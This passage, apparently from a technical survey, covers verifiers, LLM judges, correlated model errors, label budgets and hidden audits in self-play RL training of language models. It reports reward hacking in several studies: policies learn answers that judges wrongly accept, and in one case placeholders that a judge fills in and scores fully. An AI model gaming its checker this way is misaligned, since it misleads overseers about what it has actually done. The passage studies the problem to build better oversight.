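Rewarding a proposer based on the solve rate requires running the solver several times on every proposal, and one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues ran the solver in advance on a fixed collection of tasks and labelled each task useful if the solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts, or one or two of three for software bugs. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the task generator as it read the task. During RL, they used the probe's score instead of running the solver.

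| Tasks | Useful before | Useful after | Most common topic before | Most common topic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% | 32% | 74% |
| The same, with two probes | 10.1% | 17.3% | 32% | 69% |
| Coding puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% | 29% | 67% |
| The same, with two probes | 5.3% | 9.8% | 29% | 54% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar repositories, 27-billion-parameter solver | 9.8% | 19.6% | 61% | 72% |

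(For bugs, the last two columns give the share in the most commonly edited file.)

Using a single probe roughly doubled the share of useful tasks, although the probes were right only about 60 to 66 percent of the time on balanced test sets, where guessing would score 50 percent. With the smaller solver, the method needed fewer than half as many solver runs as ordinary training and produced a larger share of useful tasks. Ordinary training, which runs the solver during training, raised the share only to 14.0 percent.

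The coding puzzles became less varied. With the 3-billion-parameter solver, about three quarters of them ended up being about sorting and ordering. Using two probes and taking the lower score as the reward reversed only part of this narrowing. Mathematics problems became more concentrated with one solver and less concentrated with the other.

"Useful" here means only that a task has the right solve rate, which the disjunctive theorems in the Lean experiment also had. Wolf and colleagues measured the tasks against a fixed solver, so their results don't show whether a model would learn more from a hundred puzzles if 20 were useful but mostly about sorting, or if 10 were useful and more varied.

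### Harder questions, less varied text

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured how tasks change during an Absolute Zero run. They took 800 questions from different stages of training and had models answer each one eight times. The models solved later questions less often and gave longer answers to them, so the proposer did learn to write harder questions. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choice of next word is, fell both when it was proposing questions and when it was solving them, though it stayed higher when proposing. Entropy can fall while the range of topics stays the same, because it measures variety in wording.

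Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer for a solve rate of 50 percent. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 2 percent and entropy hardly changed, which suggests that adjusting the target solve rate does little to restore variety.

They also argue that self-play can't take a model past what it could already do. Each update only adjusts the probability of answers the model has produced, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A more practical version of the argument limits how much the probability of a rare answer can grow in one update, but the growth can compound over hundreds of updates. Their measurements support the claim better than the theorem does. The trained models beat the originals when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the lead disappeared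 when each had many.

Wang and colleagues, whose 15-round run of R-Zero went into decline, turned their measure of new material into a stopping rule. Training ends when, for two rounds in a row, the text is barely harder to predict than the previous round's. The rule would probably have stopped that run near its best performance. They also give more weight to questions that are harder to predict than the last round's average. This favours unfamiliar text, useful or not, and would presumably have given more weight to the first disjunctive theorems.

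Acikgoz and colleagues found that their smaller models improved quickly during five rounds of self-play, peaked at around the third, then levelled off or got slightly worse. A 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the fifth. They suggest that a small model reaches the limit of what it knows sooner. Training on human-curated examples after self-play raised the score above what either kind of training achieved alone.

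### Fixed tasks run out too

These problems don't make a fixed set of tasks the better choice, because training on one can also stall. Plain RL on the 3,323 theorems levelled off with 1,346 still unproved, and one variant eventually found almost no new proofs to learn from. A model trained directly on GASP's 146 hard questions solved none of them, because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

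Freezing the proposer would stop it from exploiting its reward, but in the Lean experiment this did worse than training it, even when it was trained without the Guide. The frozen Conjecturer's theorems didn't degenerate, but the Solver mastered them, so fewer were suitably hard and the method gradually turned back into plain RL. It still beat plain RL overall.

| Experiment | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
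|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, average score | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| CompassPlay's rerun of Absolute Zero, coding | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| The same rerun, mathematics | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Tool-R0, tool-calling | 41.7 | 47.8 |

The two Absolute Zero experiments rewarded trained proposers only for difficulty, and training them made little difference. Tool-R0 also rewarded the proposer for tasks that made sense, and there training it added 6 points. The benefit of training a proposer probably also depends on how long the run is, because a frozen proposer does most of its harm after the solver has caught up with it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached olympiad level in formal mathematics, used a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems while working on a particular target.

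## Whether a different model makes an independent checker

More varied tasks don't correct a wrong expected output. A developer can use a second model to catch one, but this helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption about people. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority output is used. If the versions fail independently, two reliable ones will almost never fail on the same input.

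### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th version. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time.

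Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' failure rates. If failures are independent, then for any one input

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇ ÷ (1 − p₂₇)),

where P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. At the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. The experiment produced 1,255, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

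About half of the faults involved two or more programs. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed a poor grasp of geometry. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements.

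Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

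The most common mistake was again geometric. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but these programs report that they don't. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

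Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. The published numbers fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. At least two of those 18 appear in 31 percent of the possible groups of three, and 31 percent of 419 is almost exactly the 131 failures that remained after voting. Voting removed the failures that only one program had and left most of the shared ones. The experiment used only one specification, so the proportions may differ for other tasks.

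### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

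Choosing a model from another company reduced agreement on errors surprisingly little. On the first dataset, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. The difference was 6.6 points on the second dataset, where Kim and colleagues also allowed for architecture and size. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often.

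Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A wrong option may look plausible to everyone, and if the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

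Suppose two models each get 70 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, they will both be right 49 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option 3 percent of the time, so the expected agreement is 52 percent. If they actually agree 76 percent of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 76 is halfway between 52 and 100. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers.

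Models also give higher marks to models similar to them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without access to the correct ones, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

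Programs written by different models often fail the same tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share F₁ × F₂ ÷ T failures on average by chance, or 0.4 failures if each fails two of ten tests. On ordinary tests, 66 percent of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts, and on edge cases 72 percent did. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess comes from tests that are hard for any program.

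When five programs from at least two models voted, they achieved 44 percent of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent. Five programs from the same model achieved 24 percent. Varying the prompt made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and Goel found that errors converge as accuracy rises. Nogueira and colleagues count two programs as overlapping when both fail a test, even if their outputs differ, and they selected problems of medium difficulty. Either choice might explain the conflict. Kim's measure is more relevant to a checker that compares answers, because such a checker passes a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same one.

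### Training against a judge

These studies measured models without training them further. Training can also move a policy towards the errors its judge misses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K's grade-school word problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The model answered each training question four times. The same model then judged the answers without seeing the correct answer, and DPO training on pairs of answers favoured those the judge accepted. Zhou required the answers in a structured data format with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which kept accuracy low on fairly easy problems. A separate comparison with the correct answers measured accuracy but did not affect training.

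On the full test set, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the two rates hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

Other models, which had played no part in the training, were also more likely to accept the new wrong answers. The table shows results from one run.

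| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4-billion Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

This was the mildest of three runs. On average, the panel accepted 65 percent of wrong answers after training. In runs that used the panel itself as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent, and that of a larger Qwen model outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent.

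The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let A be the share of answers that are right, and let a and b again be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

gap = (1 − A) × b − A × (1 − a) ≤ 1 − A.

The model's accuracy was 0.21 at the start, so the gap could be at most 0.79, and it reached 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy was 0.84, so the limit was 0.16, and the gap was 0.09. No gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model answered correctly 89 percent of the time.

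Zhou calls the limit falsifiable, but it holds automatically because a judge can't accept more than 100 percent of the answers. Zhou did find empirically that training barely changed accuracy, so the policy's starting accuracy shows how large the gap can become.

### Why a panel shares the weakness

A judge without the correct answer may respond mainly to how convincing an answer looks. If all the judges do this, they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5 percent of wrong answers, but here all three accept about 36 percent. If training then teaches the policy to make every wrong answer convincing, the figure rises to 73 percent.

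Zhou proves that this problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, including unanimity and majority voting. The proof assumes that every judge becomes more likely to accept as an answer becomes more convincing, so it doesn't cover a panel in which one member runs a program or looks up the answer.

In Zhou's experiment, the panel failed mostly because training had made its members lenient. Even the strictest member accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers on its own. Correlation between verdicts was only a small part of the problem. The panel unanimously accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, and independent judges with the same acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted 47 percent.

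A panel can work well when its members know what a right answer looks like. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas and rewarded ideas that matched the method in a published paper. Their judges could read the paper's abstract. On 177 examples that experts had labelled, 85 percent of the ideas that a single judge accepted were true matches. When two analysts debated and a judge decided, the figure was 100 percent, although all three ran on the same model. The researchers tested each change to the judges on these same examples, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the panel would do on new ones. They also use the panel only to decide whether an idea matches the abstract, not whether the idea is good.

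### Answering before judging

Zhou then told the judge to work out the answer itself before scoring, which didn't help much. It still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou next made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding that answer gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of the right answers.

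A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it answers independently, its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 percent here. The observed rate of 72 percent therefore shows that the policy's answer influenced the judge.

When Zhou used the judge's hidden-candidate verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the model's accuracy didn't improve in this short experiment.

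The result depends on what caused the policy's errors. The policy was wrong 80 percent of the time because it had to answer without reasoning, while the same model got 93 percent of the problems right as a judge, so its mistakes in the two roles had different causes. In the dates example, the model misreads the question, and it would probably do so in both roles. A judge that misreads it 60 percent of the time would write down 4 and accept a wrong 4 just as often. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors.

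Longer reasoning may also explain part of the improvement. In a repeat with Gemma as the policy, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or word fragments), while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason step by step. Only three of the five Gemma runs with the ordinary judge showed inflated acceptance, so the policy doesn't always learn to exploit the judge's weakness.

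The study has one author and mainly covers small models and school mathematics, in a format chosen to keep accuracy low. The remedy also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most open-ended work.

A judge can even help a policy cheat by supplying the answer itself. During training, Salimi and colleagues' policy learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which had been given the abstract, filled in the missing idea, compared it with the abstract and gave full marks.

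### What makes checkers differ

Two models with different weights can still make the same mistakes. The code writer and test writer in Code-A1 began as copies of one model, and models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a checker from a different company reduces shared errors only slightly. Different training data should help more, but developers of commercial models rarely disclose enough about their data to choose a checker on that basis. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues found that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

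Checking with a different method can catch errors that a second model might repeat. For the circle problem, a checker could try thousands of possible centres and see whether any circle of the given radius contains all three points. For the points above, it would soon find one centred near (5, 0). Another model that used the formula for the circle through all three points would repeat the error, but the search doesn't use that formula. The search would still fail if its author had misread the specification, for instance by taking the given radius as a diameter.

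Hiding the policy's answer from the checker keeps that answer from influencing it, but both models could still make the same mistake on their own. Using a different model is meant to address this second source of error, so a developer can combine the two measures, for example by having a model from another company write a brute-force solution without seeing the policy's code.

### A weaker checker with different mistakes

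The most independent checker available may be less capable than the policy. The earlier formula for accepted work shows when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, 300 of them wrong. (The acceptance rates in the table are invented.)

| Checker | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, but shares many of the policy's errors | 665 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 15% |
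| Weaker, with mostly different errors | 490 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 3% |
| Both must accept, with independent verdicts | 466 of 700 | 6 of 300 | 1.3% |

The weaker checker rejects 30 percent of the right attempts, but its rewards are much cleaner. The harm from these rejections depends on how they are distributed across problems. If the checker solves each problem once and compares answers, it accepts or rejects all the right attempts at a problem together. When its answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, every attempt scores zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem under the group-relative rule. An error that the policy shares does more harm, because training reinforces the attempts that match it.

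The harm from a weak checker is therefore mostly lost tasks, which will tend to be the hard ones that a strong policy needs. Below some level of ability, the checker stops being useful. In a test without training, Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each coding problem and let a judge choose among them. The table shows how far the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed the real tests.

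| Judge | Judges the program directly | Writes its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 38 points | 23 points |

Writing a solution first helped the larger judge but made the smaller one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that differences between models are useful in training. They fine-tuned small models on 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on the small models' answers. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent, surpassing the small models, which had reached 79.2 percent through fine-tuning. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two models' errors differed most. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference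 in accuracy. Training on correct answers instead brought the larger models to 86.3 percent.

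## How much outside checking a training loop needs

In a study by Goel and colleagues, the larger models learned more from correct answers than from another model's answers, but a developer may only be able to afford correct answers for a small share of the work. The developer can use outside checks as training labels, as a filter on tasks, or as a hidden audit that measures how often the loop is wrong.

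Developers should first apply any filter that a program can run, because it costs almost nothing. Running each program twice was enough to keep Pu and colleagues' solvers from collapsing. But no program can check a question in English this way, so the developer has to pay for answers.

### What wrong votes do

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage wrong labels do and how many true labels it takes to prevent it. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on 17,398 mathematics questions, labeling each by a vote among eight attempts. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after the share of correct labels had been falling. When the researchers used the known answers to exclude questions with wrong labels, training stayed stable, which suggests that wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

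Rewards other than voting can collapse too. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried several rewards based on a model's own outputs, including its confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. How soon it fell depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, so a short run on a few questions may need less outside checking.

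### Choosing which labels to buy

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a simple test of whether a faulty check is tolerable. With a for the share of right attempts that the check accepts and b for the share of wrong ones, as before, it defines

J = a − b.

If J is above zero, errors in the check mostly slow learning down. If J is below zero, wrong attempts get more reward on average than right ones, so training reinforces them. On a question that the policy and the check misread in the same way, a is 0 and b is 1, so J is −1. A developer who looks only at the average J could miss such questions, because if J is 0.9 on 95 percent of questions and −1 on the rest, the average is still about 0.8. True labels are most useful on those 5 percent.

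Wang and colleagues rank questions by how much a true label would change the update. They calculate the group-relative advantages of the eight attempts twice, once with the voted label and once with the true one, and take the distance between the two sets of numbers (the square root of the sum of squared differences). The table shows this calculation for the dates question, where the right answer is 5.

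| Eight answers | Voted label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five 5s, three 4s | 5 (right) | 0 |
| Five 4s, three 5s | 4 (wrong) | 5.66 |
| Two 4s, one 5, five different wrong answers | 4 (wrong) | 4.41 |
| Five 4s, three different wrong answers | 4 (wrong) | 2.83 |
| Eight 4s | 4 (wrong) | 0 |

The distance is greatest when the vote is wrong and all the other attempts are right, because the voted label then reverses every reward. In the last row the model always makes the same mistake, and a true label wouldn't help because there is no correct attempt to reward. Getting labels this way can stop an error from spreading, but it can't remove one that the model already makes every time.

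Calculating the distance requires the true answer, which the developer hasn't bought yet. The method, called CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers on the true answers bought so far. Their inputs are the spread and length of the model's answers and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether each voted label is right, and CARE keeps the labels with the highest estimated reliability, which cover a quarter of the questions in most runs. The second predicts the distance for the remaining questions. CARE buys true labels for those with the highest predictions, up to 20 percent of each batch, and discards the rest.

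| Task and model | Before training | Votes only | Votes, plus 20% true labels at random | CARE, 20% true labels | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic puzzles, 4 billion | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
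| Logic puzzles, 8 billion | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

(The figures are average accuracy in percent.)

On mathematics, CARE achieved between 85 and 95 percent of the gain from labelling every question. Labelling the same number of questions at random was no better than voting alone, because training still included the wrong votes on the other questions. Random labelling worked better when the researchers removed all the votes and trained only on the labelled questions.

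Discarding doubtful votes seems to matter at least as much as obtaining the right labels. Another comparison used the true distances to choose which labels to obtain but kept the votes on everything else. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.5 on mathematics, 4 points below CARE, which could only estimate the distances.

The 20 percent budget applies to each batch, and training went through the questions twice, so the share of distinct questions with a bought answer could be anywhere from 20 to 40 percent. With the smallest model, CARE needed a 40 percent budget to match full labelling. Wang and colleagues simulated the purchases using answers already in the dataset, tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and manually set the share of votes to keep for each model.

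### A small set of true labels

Other methods start with a fixed set of labels. R-Few added a few thousand human examples to self-play but left the wrong votes on generated questions uncorrected. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use true labels to decide which votes to trust. They track the share of attempts that match each question's true or voted label across passes over the data. An unlabelled question enters training only if its record resembles the average for labelled questions.

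The table shows the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Votes on 45,000 questions | 38.2 |
| 1,000 true labels | 39.4 |
| 1,000 true labels, plus votes on 3,000 questions | 39.2 |
| 1,000 true labels, plus selected votes from 3,000 questions | 42.6 |
| 4,000 true labels | 43.1 |
| 4,000 true labels, plus selected votes from 12,000 questions | 45.6 |
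| 45,000 true labels | 45.5 |

Training on 1,000 true labels improved results slightly more than training on 45,000 votes. With no votes added, 4,000 true labels gave 91 percent of the gain from the full set of labels. In the paper's results, the method with 4,000 labels does worse than full labelling on AIME 2024 and AMC, contrary to the claim in the abstract that it does better on every benchmark.

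The selection rule may not separate wrong votes from right ones. In the earlier five-round example, agreement rose both on the question with the wrong vote and on the one with the right vote, so both records could look like those of labelled questions. However, Yang and colleagues found that the model was more accurate on unlabelled questions whose records were closer to those of the labelled ones.

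Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got useful training from even fewer labels. With eight questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 questions was doing about as well at that point. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 10.8 points from eight questions, and the Llama models needed at least 512 to improve much on new problems. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much relevant material each model saw in pretraining.

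Eight answers can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out skills that the Qwen model already had. The number of labels needed to raise a benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to correct a particular misreading. If a model misreads date ranges and none of the eight questions involves one, those labels won't correct the error.

Labels can also train a filter. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, used a few labelled examples to train a classifier that judges whether a model's reasoning is valid. They fine-tuned the model only on reasoning that the classifier accepted with high confidence. This makes it possible to screen many examples with few labels, but a classifier trained without any examples of a misread date range will probably miss that error.

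### A hidden audit, step by step

Benchmark scores can rise while a loop rewards some errors, and the developer can measure those errors only with checks that have no influence on training. An audit could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer decides how often to audit and what result would stop the run.
2. At each audit, the developer draws a random sample of the attempts that the verifier has accepted since the last one, and a second sample of those it rejected.
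3. A checker outside the loop works out the answer from the task alone, then compares it with the attempt. For the dates task, this could be a person with a calendar who hasn't seen the expected output.
4. The developer estimates accuracy from both samples and compares it with the average reward.
5. The results stay out of the rewards, the filters and the graders' instructions.

If R is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, e the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, and m the share of rejected attempts that are right, then

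reward − accuracy = R × e − (1 − R) × m.

The two kinds of error can cancel each other out, so the developer needs to track e and m as well as the gap. In this invented run, the reward keeps increasing after accuracy has almost stopped rising.

| Audit | Accepted (R) | Wrong among accepted (e) | Right among rejected (m) | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 3% | 2% | 40% | 0 points |
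| Middle | 60% | 10% | 5% | 56% | 4 points |
| Late | 80% | 30% | 10% | 58% | 22 points |

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) hides the known answers to some questions from training and uses them only to measure how many generated labels are right. Zhou's judge study ran its hidden check on questions the policy had not trained on, which shows what the policy has learned. A developer would want both that kind of check and a sample of accepted training attempts, because the sample shows directly what the loop is rewarding.

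### How many attempts to check

Suppose a checker examines 300 accepted attempts and finds no errors. If a share e of all accepted attempts is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − e)³⁰⁰.

If the error rate e were 1 percent, the chance of a clean sample would be 4.9 percent, and at higher error rates it would be lower. A developer who gets a clean sample can therefore put the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For a clean sample of n attempts, the upper limit at that confidence is approximately 3 ÷ n.

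| Attempts checked | Errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) needed a set of mathematics labels that were all wrong, so they had a GPT-5 judge remove any that were right. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, found no mistakes, and estimated that its error rate was below 3 percent.

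In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy was 1.5 percent lower with 10 percent of the labels wrong than with clean labels, and 9.8 percent lower with all of them wrong. An error rate below 1 percent should therefore do little harm to the average score, but the errors could still include every question of one type. If date tasks make up 0.5 percent of accepted work and all of them are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 22 percent chance of containing none. A developer who suspects a particular kind of task should sample it separately.

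The calculation assumes that the sample is random and the attempts are independent. The labels that CARE collects can't double as an audit, because it deliberately chooses questions where the vote is probably wrong. If the sample has ten attempts at each of 30 questions, the attempts at a question may all share any mistake its grader makes. A sample with no errors found would then count as only 30 checks, and the limit would rise to about 10 percent. Checking one attempt at each of 300 questions avoids this.

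Finally, the calculation assumes that the checker is right. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2 percent. If the checker misreads the task in the same way as the policy, no sample size will reveal the error.

### When an audit stops being independent

An audit loses its value when the developer uses it to make choices. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a grader, each with a true error rate of 1 percent, and audits 300 attempts for each. The chance that at least one version has no errors in its sample is about 63 percent. If the developer keeps that version and reports an error rate below 1 percent, confidence in that claim should be much lower than 95 percent, because the error-free sample was probably luck.

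Auditing the same 300 questions each time causes a related problem. If the audit finds three faulty graders and the developer fixes them, the next audit will find no faults, but similar faults elsewhere in the training set will remain. After several rounds, a clean audit shows mainly that the graders for those 300 questions have been fixed.

The remedy is to draw new questions after every change. When Zhu and Kang found errors in their judge's decisions, they added the error patterns to its instructions and tested it on a new random sample. A developer can also keep one sample that nobody looks at until all the decisions are final. Both options use up labels, so a plan for outside checking should set some aside from the start. An audit of 300 attempts is small compared with the roughly 3,500 labels that CARE uses in each pass through its questions.

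### What each outside source can reveal

| Source | Shared errors it can reveal | Shared errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Wrong predictions of what a program does, and slips in arithmetic | A misreading already written into the program |
| Existing repositories | Changes that break behaviour the project's developers tested | Faults in behaviour they never tested, or mistakes in their tests |
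| Human labels | Misreadings of a request that a careful reader would avoid | Mistakes that people make too, and requests with more than one fair reading |
| Later real-world outcomes | Misreadings that the models and the labellers share | Errors with no visible consequence, or with consequences that nobody traces back |

Human labels are less reliable than developers often assume. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases with human-written queries as answers. One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A developer who audited a training loop against the original labels would have reported many errors that were actually mistakes in the labels.

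Real-world outcomes can also reveal labellers' mistakes. If an agent books a hall from 2 to 6 March but pays for only four days, the organisers will find out when another group arrives on the last morning. By then the model may have made the same mistake for many other customers, and the developer still has to work out which training tasks led it to miscount the days.
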